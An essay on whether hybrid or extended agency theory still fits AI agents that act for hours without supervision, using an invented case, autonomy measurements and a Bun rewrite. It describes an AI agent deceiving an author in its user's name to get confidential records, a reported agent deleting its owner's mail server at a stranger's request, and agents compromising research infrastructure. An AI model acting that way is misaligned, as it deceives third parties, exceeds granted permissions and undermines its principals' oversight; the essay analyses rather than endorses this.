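# Whether hybrid agency still fits as AI systems act with less human involvement

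## What are the ways of describing an AI agent's action?

Hybrid agency is the idea that when a person acts with a machine, the two together form a single agent, called a hybrid agent. Philosophers disagree about what follows from this. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) argues that no hybrid agent could be morally responsible for what it does. Hybrid agency developed around examples such as tools, cars and decision aids, which someone was using or supervising. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking many steps with tools such as a web browser or an e-mail account. The idea is harder to apply to them because they may keep working for hours after the person who started them has turned to other things. Rival descriptions treat such a system as somebody's instrument, as a go-between that shapes what people do, or as an agent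 in its own right.

An invented case, the weekend agent, shows how these descriptions differ. On Friday at 18:00 the head of a research group tells an AI agent to reproduce a published analysis by Monday at 09:00. She gives it one instruction, a computing budget of 500 euros and access to her e-mail. Over the next 63 hours it takes 4,000 steps, and she checks none of them. The agent finds that a dataset is missing. Her instruction doesn't mention writing to anyone, but the agent writes to the author of the original analysis in her name and falsely states that the journal requires the data. The author believes the message and sends confidential records.

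Who deceived the author?

A defender of hybrid agency would say that the researcher and the system acted together. She contributed the goal, the mailbox and her name, and the system contributed the plan and the false sentence. Without either of them, the author would not have received this message. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) holds a strong version of this view, called extended agency, in which everything indispensable to an action is part of the subject that performs it.

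Another way to describe the action is to say that the researcher did it, using the AI agent as an instrument. On this instrumental view, people are responsible for an AI agent's actions because they made, sold or used it, much as they can be responsible for what a guard dog does. Köhler (2020) defends this view in *Instrumental Robots* against Sven Nyholm, who thinks that a machine and the person supervising it act together.

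The mediation view also treats people as the actors, but its defenders think technology does more than carry out people's wishes. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, drawing on the sociologist Bruno Latour, argues that technologies shape what people perceive, decide and do, and so help constitute their actions. In this case, the researcher approached a colleague through a system that determined whom she approached and on what pretext.

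Finally, the AI agent may be a separate agent that did the deceiving itself. It had a goal, registered that something was missing, and acted to remove the obstacle, which is roughly what Christian List and Philip Pettit require of an agent. In that case, the researcher started a series of events in which the AI agent lied.

Popular arguments tend to describe AI only as a tool or as an autonomous actor. *Behind the Paper*, a note on an article about "co-agency" between people and AI, argues that the debate swings between these two views and that both leave out the people and institutions who delegate and supervise.

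### Agents and their actions

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers' standard conception explains both through intention. On one common version, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, even if it is unintentional under another. For example, if you intentionally turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar without meaning to, alerting the burglar is still something you did.

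This produces an awkward result when applied to the weekend agent. A person can alert a burglar or mislead a colleague by accident, but deceiving someone, in the ordinary sense, requires intent. So the researcher, who intentionally started the system on Friday evening, can't also have unintentionally deceived the author. If she is the only agent involved, then no agent intended the author's false belief, and strictly speaking nobody deceived anyone. If an intention did lie behind the false sentence, it was the system's, or at least the system had some internal state that functioned as an intention.

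Computer scientists use the word "agent" more loosely. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report on two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents with e-mail accounts and other tools misbehave. They use "AI agent" to mean a system that runs on a language model and can plan and act towards goals over many rounds. They expressly make no claim about its moral agency or inner experience, so calling a system an agent in this sense leaves open whether it has moral standing.

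The two usages conflict often enough that philosophers and AI researchers held a symposium on the matter in May 2026. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises it. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, argued there that agency in the philosophical sense includes pursuing one's own ends, whereas an AI agent's goals come from outside. He also warned that calling these systems agents may confuse people about responsibility and trust. The weekend agent only partly fits his description. Its overall goal came from the researcher, but its intermediate aim of getting the data out of the author did not, and pursuing that aim caused the harm.

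At the same symposium Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed distinguishing levels of agency instead of asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour and some adaptation to an environment. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. Sebo connected responsibility more closely with the intentional and rational levels. He also cautioned against holding AI to a stricter standard than human beings, whose own aims depend a good deal on biology and upbringing.

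For questions of responsibility, a simpler division between moral and minimal agents is usually enough. A moral agent, in Köhler's terms, has the capacities needed to be morally responsible, as normal adults do. A minimal agent lacks some of these capacities but still pursues goals based on representations of its surroundings. Köhler's examples are non-human animals and children. Köhler and Sebo use "minimal" differently, since Köhler's minimal agents already have something like beliefs and intentions, which would place them on Sebo's intentional level. Köhler adopts the assumption, shared by most philosophers writing on the subject, that present AI systems are at most minimal agents, and does not defend it at length. He remarks that without this assumption the puzzle about responsibility would largely disappear, because one could judge an AI system's conduct as one judges an adult's.

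"Autonomy" also has different meanings. Robotics engineers call a system autonomous when it performs its tasks more or less without human intervention, which can be called operational autonomy. In Kantian ethics, autonomy is self-government, a rational being's capacity to bind itself by its own principles. The weekend agent has a great deal of operational autonomy, but that doesn't show that it governs itself in the Kantian sense. Operational autonomy also depends as much on how people use the software as on the software itself. If the researcher had insisted on approving every outgoing message, the same software would have had less of it.

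### Responsibility and the responsibility gap

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge someone morally responsible is to credit her with certain powers and capacities, and to see her behaviour as arising in the right way from her exercise of them. Causal responsibility only requires bringing something about. A young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. An adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch, with no reason to expect it, has caused the explosion but may deserve no blame. Responsibility traditionally requires that the agent have control over the action and know what she is doing, two conditions that Hakli and Mäkelä trace back to Aristotle.

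The researcher clearly bears some causal responsibility, since the message would not have been sent without her instruction and her mailbox. Her moral responsibility is harder to settle. She did not know about the message or choose its words. But she could have checked, and she let the system use her mailbox unsupervised, so her ignorance differs from that of the person at the switch.

If nobody meets the conditions, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one fittingly is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised this problem for machines that keep learning while in use. In one of his examples, a Mars vehicle records what different kinds of terrain look like and how easy they were to cross, steers by those records, and falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say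 that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to assume responsibility for what it does.

Matthias also observes that a program moving through the internet acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may be unable to intervene, perhaps because she learns of a fault only much later. This is closer to the weekend agent's case than the Mars vehicle is. The researcher is in much the same position as that creator, but she put herself there. She could have opened her sent mail on Saturday, whereas no one could have followed the Mars vehicle minute by minute, because a radio signal takes twenty minutes to arrive, by Matthias's figure.

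Köhler would not count every blameless harm as a responsibility gap. He thinks that if the risk was low and everyone took due care, the harm was an accident, and it is right to think that no one is responsible. Showing that there is a gap therefore requires showing both that no one is fittingly responsible and that someone ought to be. With the weekend agent, the second is easier to argue, since a lie led the author to give up confidential records.

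### Who acted, and who should answer for it

Writers on AI agents often treat who acted and who should answer for the result as one question. Hanson does so openly. He finds it uncontroversial that moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out, so expanding the acting subject also expands what bears the responsibility. Hanson's *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* goes further and treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Giere's *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* replied that an object's causal necessity to an outcome is not enough to assign it moral responsibility. The objection is persuasive here, because the server that delivered the false message was also causally necessary, and no one would blame it.

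The two questions can have different answers. Köhler grants that AI systems act, but he still looks for responsibility among the people who design and use them. By contrast, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that a jurisdiction might treat the AI itself as the entity to sanction when no human operator can be reached. This may happen because the owner has died or hides behind anonymous shell companies. One could accept this proposal as a way to close a gap in accountability without believing that the AI is a moral agent. The weekend agent is an easier case for accountability, because the researcher is alive and her name is on the message.

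In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an AI agent deleted its owner's mail server because someone other than the owner had asked it to. It is clear which system deleted the server, but not who was at fault. They list five candidates: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, the developers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted access to the computer's command line, and the company whose training produced a model that gave way under pressure. The answer, they add, depends on whether one asks how people do assign blame, how they should, or how courts settle fault. In the weekend case, no outsider made a request, so that candidate drops out, but the author becomes a new one for releasing confidential records on the basis of an e-mail.

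### When a description fits

A description of an AI agent's action fits if it identifies what produced the action, assigns responsibility for it defensibly, and guides people beforehand.

Identifying what produced the action means finding the contributions that made the difference between an honest attempt at reproduction and a deceit. A list of everything without which the action would not have happened is too broad, since it would include the electricity supply. The contributions that mattered might lie in the wording of the instruction, the training of the model, or the decision to let messages go out unread. A description that obscures one of them fits badly, even if everything in it is true.

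A defensible assignment of responsibility depends on what people controlled and knew at the time. Some philosophers prefer a forward-looking account, which justifies blame and praise by their good effects, such as giving people a motive to behave better next time. Critics point out that this account can justify blaming someone known to be innocent if the effects are good enough. It would therefore be wrong to blame the researcher for the deceit merely because she is the easiest person to discipline. It would also be wrong to divide responsibility among so many people and devices that no one owes the author an explanation.

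A description of an agent's action should help people make decisions before anything has gone wrong. At 17:55 on Friday the researcher can still withhold access to her mailbox, require approval for outgoing messages, or plan to check in on Saturday. A description fits better if someone who accepts it would be likely to choose well among these options. The framework in *Behind the Paper* is meant to guide such choices by having people who delegate to an AI system consider how much initiative it takes, how far its decisions reach, how they will supervise it and who will be accountable.

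A description of an AI agent's action can be inaccurate about what caused the action and still encourage people to be careful, or the reverse. Suppose a researcher lets an AI agent send email from her account, and one message contains a false sentence. "She did it, with an instrument" explains poorly where the sentence came from, but a researcher who believed it would think twice before giving an agent access to her email. "The AI agent did it" may be more accurate about the sentence's origin, but it would give her an excuse in advance.

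## How much do people still do when an AI agent works for hours?

How long an AI agent runs doesn't reliably show how much people contribute, since they may do most of their work before it starts or after it stops. Human involvement has six parts: starting the task, choosing its goal, granting permissions, watching the work, being able to stop or correct it, and updating the system afterwards.

Some of these are easy to confuse. A person who starts an AI agent usually chooses its goal too, but if that agent starts others to help it, they work towards her goal even though she didn't start them. Someone may watch a system she can't stop, or have a stop button within reach but never look at the screen. Updating means changing the instructions, permissions or software because of what happened, which affects the next run but can't undo the previous one.

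People have most clearly cut back on watching agents closely and approving each step. They still choose most of the overall goals and often correct agents during long tasks, at least in the settings where this has been measured.

### Task length is not running time

The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

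In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours, though that estimate predates a statistical correction METR made in March 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for it as "at least" 16 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. METR (2026) also reported that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, so METR needs longer tasks to test stronger models.

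Anthropic describes the Mythos result as how long the model "could work", which is easy to misread. The hours measure how difficult a task is for a skilled person who is new to the project. METR says explicitly that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a 16-hour task may take an agent far less than 16 hours. The figures also don't show that anyone would leave an agent alone with such a task, especially when the stated chance of success is only one half.

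METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually check whether the agent succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The weekend agent's task resembles CORE-Bench, another test that Anthropic describes, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. But CORE-Bench supplies the data, and the weekend agent's trouble began when it found a dataset missing.

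### What users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides more direct evidence of how people use AI agents. It examines interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' own software. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then declined somewhat. Turn length did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed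 to the rise along with better models.

The weekend agent's 63 hours is extreme by this standard, at 84 times as long as 45 minutes. But the 45-minute figure comes only from interactive sessions. Anthropic's later work on Claude Code also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic acknowledges is a substantial share of activity. A task that someone starts on Friday and collects on Monday may well belong to the share that nobody has measured.

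By default, Claude Code requires users to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic thinks that users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The interruption rate also doesn't show how closely users watched the turns they didn't interrupt.

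People were less involved in tool calls for harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across the whole sample, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop. These figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not see any later review outside the tool calls.

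Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer, and the weekend agent's message to the author was the same kind of action. So a system can cause serious harm through a single irreversible action even if people can correct almost everything else it does.

Whether people get a chance to correct an agent depends partly on whether it stops to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. The weekend agent didn't give the researcher this chance, because it never stopped to ask about the missing dataset.

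### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who makes the decisions instead of how long the agent runs. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change or which commands to run).

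Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16. An expert's prompt led to about twelve actions and a novice's to five, so more work per instruction doesn't necessarily mean that the person understands less of it. By comparison, the weekend agent took 4,000 steps on one instruction.

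OpenAI reports a similar division of labour among its own staff, who work with far more capable systems than most users had in 2025. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours, and people were starting more work than they could follow step by step.

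Over the six months OpenAI examined, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range. As with METR, the hours are an estimate of how long a person would need. The figure is rough because OpenAI counts only tasks with a clear outcome and uses an AI agent to classify them. The agent succeeded without any intervention in the remaining minority of these tasks, but OpenAI doesn't state how large that minority is.

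People at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Very little of the text its coding agents produced was high-level planning. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service used for training and restored it with additional restrictions.

Anthropic's internal figures show that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that people intervened less because the agent needed less help, rather than because they let more mistakes through.

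These are companies' reports about their own products, and outsiders have criticised similar evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. That criticism doesn't directly apply to session logs, which record what people did rather than what they remember doing. But the companies use AI classifiers to identify decisions and successes, and outsiders can't check the results because the sessions are private.

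### One engineer and fifty workflows

In a software project from May 2026, one person stayed heavily involved while reading only a small part of what AI agents produced. Sumner created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with around 64 instances of Claude working at once at the peak. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections.

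Sumner did much of his work before the main run. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the old program. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to carry patterns from Zig to Rust, and read through the guide Claude wrote from the discussion. He tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

Even so, the full run went wrong after about two minutes because several instances were sharing one copy of the code and issuing commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid those commands. Later, when some tests could have used up the machine's resources, he relied on limits that the operating system enforced, because this needed "stronger isolation" than instructions could provide. The machine still crashed several times.

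At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. The final change added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line per second would have taken about 280 hours, which is longer than the 11 days. Sumner instead monitored the workflows, read some of their output, and changed the process when he found a recurring fault. For example, when instances began writing long comments to justify doubtful workarounds, he told the reviewing instances to reject such code, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

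He merged the new code only after checking that the tests were really running and that the whole suite had passed on all six platforms. The tests contained about a million checks and did not depend on the language the program was written in, so he could judge a lot of code without reading it. The researcher in the weekend case had no comparable test for whether an e-mail was honest.

The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and the team has fixed all of them. Claude has also taken over some of the later maintenance. An automated testing system sends the faults it finds to Claude, which proposes repairs for people to review.

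Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used a pre-release Anthropic model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* retells the steps, including about 12 hours of fixing some 1,600 compiler errors, but relies on his account without testing it independently. The project still shows that people can stay involved when an agent's run lasts many days.

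### A scale from operator to observer

Several published scales grade the autonomy of AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts them by whether they measure the agent's performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is based on the user's role. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels.

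| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Full control of the workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Can pause the agent and request changes |
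| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs a consequential action approved | Can approve or reject, and say beforehand what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Can monitor activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues' running example is an agent that has to report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, when it reaches an article behind a paywall, it notifies the user and lets her decide what to do. At level 4, it asks for her login details and otherwise skips articles it can't open. At level 5, it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach without consulting her. The same model with the same tools could work at any level, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability.

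Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses these five levels to sort company systems by risk, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. But a single level can hide differences in how a person is involved in the same project. Sumner planned with Claude like a collaborator, let it write code without approving each change, and kept the power to alter the process throughout. The six parts record these kinds of involvement separately.

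The researcher in the weekend case is hard to place on the scale for a different reason. The scale describes the role a design offers the user, and she did not take up even the smallest role. The software could have worked at level 4, but she let it run as though it were at level 5 and did not read the logs.

### The weekend agent on the six parts

| Part | What the researcher did | Score |
|---|---|---|
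| Starting the task | Gave the instruction on Friday at 18:00 | Full |
| Choosing the goal | Chose the reproduction, but not the aim of getting records from the author | Partial |
| Granting permissions | Gave access to her e-mail and 500 euros, but approved no message | Partial |
| Watching | Checked none of the 4,000 steps | None |
| Being able to stop or correct | Could have intervened, but never did | Partial |
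| Updating afterwards | Changed nothing before Monday at 09:00 | None so far |

The score for permissions could be higher, since the agent used only access she had given it. But she may have meant the agent only to read her mail. Sumner had a smaller version of this problem when his instances used commands he hadn't thought to forbid, and he found out within minutes because he was watching.

Her ability to stop the agent is also less useful than it first appears. She could have shut it down at any time over the weekend, but she couldn't prevent a message she didn't know was coming. If she had checked her sent mail before the author replied, she could still have written to correct the lie, and the records might have stayed where they were.

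## Does extended agency theory need a closely involved person?

Extended agency theory doesn't require anyone to be closely involved in an action. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson, who developed the theory, asks only whether a person or thing was indispensable to the action. By that test, the researcher is part of the subject that wrote to the author, even though she did nothing after Friday evening. The theory does need a person for moral responsibility, because Hanson thinks only people can supply the will, awareness and free choice that responsibility requires. When nobody wanted or foresaw the harmful step, it is hard to say where these came from.

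### Hanson's argument

Hanson (2004), in *The New Superorganic*, started from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's example of a blind man walking down a street with a stick. Bateson thought the boundary of an agent shouldn't cut across the lines of communication that its activity depends on. While the man is walking, the agent is therefore the man, the stick and the street. When he reads Braille, it is the man and the raised dots. An agency in this sense lasts only as long as the activity, and its parts change from one activity to the next.

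In 2009 Hanson built an argument about moral responsibility on this idea. It has six steps:

1. An action belongs to the subject that carries it out.
2. Whatever is indispensable to the action is part of that subject.
3. Many actions need nonhuman things as well as people.
4. So the subject of such an action includes nonhuman things.
5. Moral responsibility for an action lies with its subject.
6. So moral responsibility for such an action lies with the whole, people and things together.

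The argument depends mainly on the claim about indispensability. Hanson defends this claim against methodological individualism, the view that only individual human beings act. He argues that the individual subject is a social construct only a few centuries old, and points out that many societies have held a whole clan responsible for what one member did. This history shows that people can think of subjects differently, but not that they should. Taking revenge on an offender's cousin also treats the group as the subject, and few people today would defend it.

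The law professor Edward Rubin made a different objection in a comment on Hanson's 2004 article. He argued that we can say a school of fish turns away from a shark, but we understand the event better if we know what moved each fish and how their movements were coordinated. Hanson replied that his theory has the advantage of parsimony, because one account of agency covers software that draws up wills, students using a library catalogue, and voyages of exploration.

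Hanson's clearest example is a murder. One person provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and an accomplice runs the victim down with a car. Everyone would agree that both people are responsible. Hanson adds that without the car there would have been no killing, so responsibility lies with the two people and the car together. He reasons the same way about a good deed. A toddler falls into a well, and one rescuer goes down on a rope while the other pulls them both out. The rescue needed the rope, so the rescuers and the rope are jointly responsible for it.

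Hanson thinks joint responsibility belongs only to the whole, not to the car or the rope by itself. His main computer example is Eurotransplant, a system that uses criteria such as compatibility, age and waiting time to rank patients waiting for donor organs. On his theory, the subject responsible for the ranking includes the programmers and users and also the databases, hardware and software, although none of this technology would be to blame separately.

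### Why an absent user still counts

None of the theory's six steps mentions closeness or attention. A programmer can be indispensable to an organ ranking without being there when the software produces it. The theory might seem to cover only close involvement because the people in the murder and rescue examples are at the wheel or holding the rope.

Hanson had unattended software in mind from the start. His 2004 article describes a computer that monitors a shop's stock and sends orders to a warehouse, where another computer issues the shipping instructions, "all without human input". He told his critics that expert systems working without human supervision were among the cases that had led him to extended agency. But at the time he thought that people still initiated and controlled the vast majority of activity, and that little or no social action was fully automated.

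The researcher is therefore as much a part of the extended agency as if she had supervised every step. Her absence would be harder to reconcile with a theory that requires a coupled system, as *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* by Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues does for people extended by AI.

Hanson even treats unpredictability as a reason for joint responsibility. His example is Tierra, a program that a biologist wrote to simulate evolution by natural selection. It started with a self-copying digital creature made of 80 instructions. Processor time was scarce, which favoured creatures that could copy themselves with fewer instructions. Small parasites emerged that exploited larger creatures. Some hosts became immune, and then new parasites appeared that could overcome this immunity. The biologist did nothing further to bring this about, and he could not predict it.

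Hanson argues that if a system such as Eurotransplant learned in a similar way, it would eventually be impossible to work out what each part contributed and how the parts influenced one another. The "only recourse" would then be to hold the whole responsible. Matthias drew nearly the opposite conclusion from machines that learn, because he thought nobody had enough control to take responsibility for what the machines did. On Hanson's reasoning, the case for joint responsibility gets stronger as an AI agent moves further from what anyone planned.

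But joint responsibility is not the only option when contributions can't be separated. Suppose two hunters fire at the same moment, one bullet hits a walker, and nobody can tell whose it was. Not knowing who hit the walker doesn't make the hunters a single agent. We might blame each of them for shooting without looking, whoever fired that bullet. Similarly, we could blame people for choosing to run a system whose behaviour they couldn't trace, without treating the system as part of the agent we blame.

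### Causal and moral responsibility

Giere, a philosopher of science, raised the objection that causal necessity doesn't make an object morally responsible. He was replying to Hanson's 2008 article, which took a consequentialist view of responsibility, based on the results of actions. Giere argued that this view doesn't by itself support Hanson's claim. He also thought there were good reasons, "both evolutionary and contemporary", against assigning responsibility this way.

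The 2009 version avoids part of this objection, because Hanson assigns responsibility to the whole and never to the car. But it's still unclear why the need for a car should make anything other than the two murderers responsible. Hanson answers that awareness and free choice aren't enough for responsibility, because the deed must also have been done, and that the people and the car did it together. This shows that the car was necessary for the murder, but something can be necessary for a person's responsibility without sharing it, just as a lender is necessary for a debt but doesn't owe the money.

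Hanson also considers the objection that the car is causally responsible but only people are morally responsible. He replies that we can assign different kinds of responsibility to different parts only if we can tell unequivocally what each part did, and he thinks that with computers we often can't. He quotes Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers, who wrote that giving tasks to computer systems combines human and computer behaviour in a way that makes it "impossible to disaggregate in ascribing moral responsibility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites the same work for a weaker claim, that ascribing responsibility becomes harder as systems become more complex. That claim would justify investigating more carefully, but not giving up on separate judgements.

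The reply also doesn't cover Hanson's own simple cases. He concedes that the roles of the two rescuers and the rope are easy to identify in the rescue, and the same seems true of the murder. His opponent can say there that the people are morally responsible and the objects only causally responsible. Inseparability could support joint responsibility in the case of some automated systems, but not for actions in general.

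Hanson answers the possible objection that inseparability is merely a practical difficulty with a comparison to individual people. A person's behaviour results from her genes, childhood, training and passing impulses. We rarely try to separate these influences, and we hold the person responsible as a whole. But our reason for doing so is that an adult can understand what she did, explain it and act differently next time. If AI agents are at most minimal agents, as Köhler assumes, a whole made up of a researcher, a mailbox and an AI agent can do these things only insofar as the researcher can.

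Hanson's other argument concerns degrees of responsibility. A father tells his daughter to be careful when she learns to ride a bicycle, and again when she learns to drive. If she later becomes president and can order a nuclear attack, her responsibility is far greater. She is the same careful person in all three cases, so Hanson thinks the difference must lie in three different extended agencies. A simpler explanation is that she has more to be careful about when she can do more harm, as she can with a car than with a bicycle. Her equipment then affects how much responsibility she has, but the responsibility is all hers.

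### What the person has to supply

Hanson agrees with individualists that people are not responsible for consequences that were completely unforeseeable. He also accepts that only people have the awareness and freedom that responsibility requires. So an extended agency can be responsible only if at least one person in it knew what might happen, or should have known, which covers negligence.

This makes Tierra a difficult example for him. If the biologist couldn't have foreseen the parasites, no person in the extended agency had the necessary awareness, so the extended agency as a whole can't be responsible for them either. The unpredictability that keeps us from separating contributions may also remove a condition for holding anyone responsible. The digital parasites harmed nobody, so this hardly matters in their case, but it would matter a great deal if a learning system allocated organs.

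Hanson could avoid the problem by saying that awareness of a general risk is enough for responsibility. Doctors who use a learning version of Eurotransplant might not be able to predict a particular ranking, but they would know that rankings can be wrong and that they affect who receives an organ. If responsibility instead requires that someone could have foreseen the particular error, often no one will be responsible. Hanson doesn't say how specific the awareness has to be. Porter (2021), in a thesis on harms caused by autonomous systems, argues that unforeseen harms support the view that people lack enough control and knowledge to be responsible.

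The researcher in the weekend case had at least some general awareness, since she could have expected an unsupervised AI agent to write something she wouldn't have approved. Whether she should have expected a lie depends on what she knew about how such systems behave.

The researcher's will is a harder problem. Hanson argues that nobody can intend what is impossible, so a tightrope walker's intention to cross belongs to the walker and the rope together. But the will behind that intention is in the human part. The researcher willed the reproduction of an analysis, but no person willed the false sentence. Negligence can make up for missing knowledge, but not for missing intent, which deception requires. At most, the extended agency could be responsible for negligently letting a false message go out, and the researcher's negligence is enough to explain that.

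Saying that the AI agent supplied the missing will would mean abandoning Hanson's position that inanimate things can't intend anything. It would also conflict with *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, which denies that an engineered product can have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

### Too many members

Hanson admits in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the extended agency in the murder includes the car's fuel, the weather and the condition of the road. He thinks we can ignore elements that are inconsequential, such as the car's make and year, or constant, such as gravity and oxygen. But he gives no rule for deciding which elements are inconsequential. Fuel is neither inconsequential nor constant, since the murder would have failed if the tank had been empty.

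Hanson's 2004 article suggests how far an agency could spread. It draws on John Law's study of fifteenth-century Portuguese voyages, which counts the winds, the currents and the hospitality of people on the West African coast as parts of the network involved. That may be a good way to explain a voyage, but if the sailors had committed a crime on arrival, it would be odd to say that the wind shared responsibility for it.

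The murder example has a worse problem. The plan only worked because the victim ran into the street, so the victim was indispensable to the action and, by Hanson's criterion, part of the subject that committed the murder. Hanson could reply that the parts have to collude, a word he uses when he explains why agency extends beyond people. That would exclude the victim, but it would also exclude the car, unless "collude" just means being needed, in which case the victim colluded too. The same problem arises in the weekend case. The deception succeeded only because the author believed the message, so the author would belong to the extended agency that did the deceiving.

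In *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, Heersmink (2016) uses the term "moral bloat" for spreading moral agency over too many artifacts. He directs the charge at Verbeek, but it also applies to Hanson's criterion. Heersmink thinks an artifact can change a moral outcome without being part of the agent. For example, traffic signs help a driver find her way, but they aren't closely integrated with her thinking. A personalised map on her phone might be, depending partly on how much information it exchanges with her and how long she has relied on it.

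A criterion of this kind would exclude the fuel, the wind and the victim. It would probably also mean that the researcher and the AI agent were not a single agent over the weekend, since they exchanged nothing for 63 hours. If Hanson keeps indispensability as his criterion, the absent researcher stays in the extended agency, but so do the mail server and the deceived author. If he requires close integration instead, he can exclude the server and the author, but his theory will need a closely involved person.

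Even where a person and an artifact form an extended agent, Heersmink holds only the human controller responsible. In one of his examples, Apple's own maps, introduced in 2012, directed some drivers heading for an airport in Alaska onto a taxiway. Heersmink thinks it made sense for Apple to remove the executive in charge and that drivers who follow such directions can bear some responsibility too, but he doesn't blame the map.

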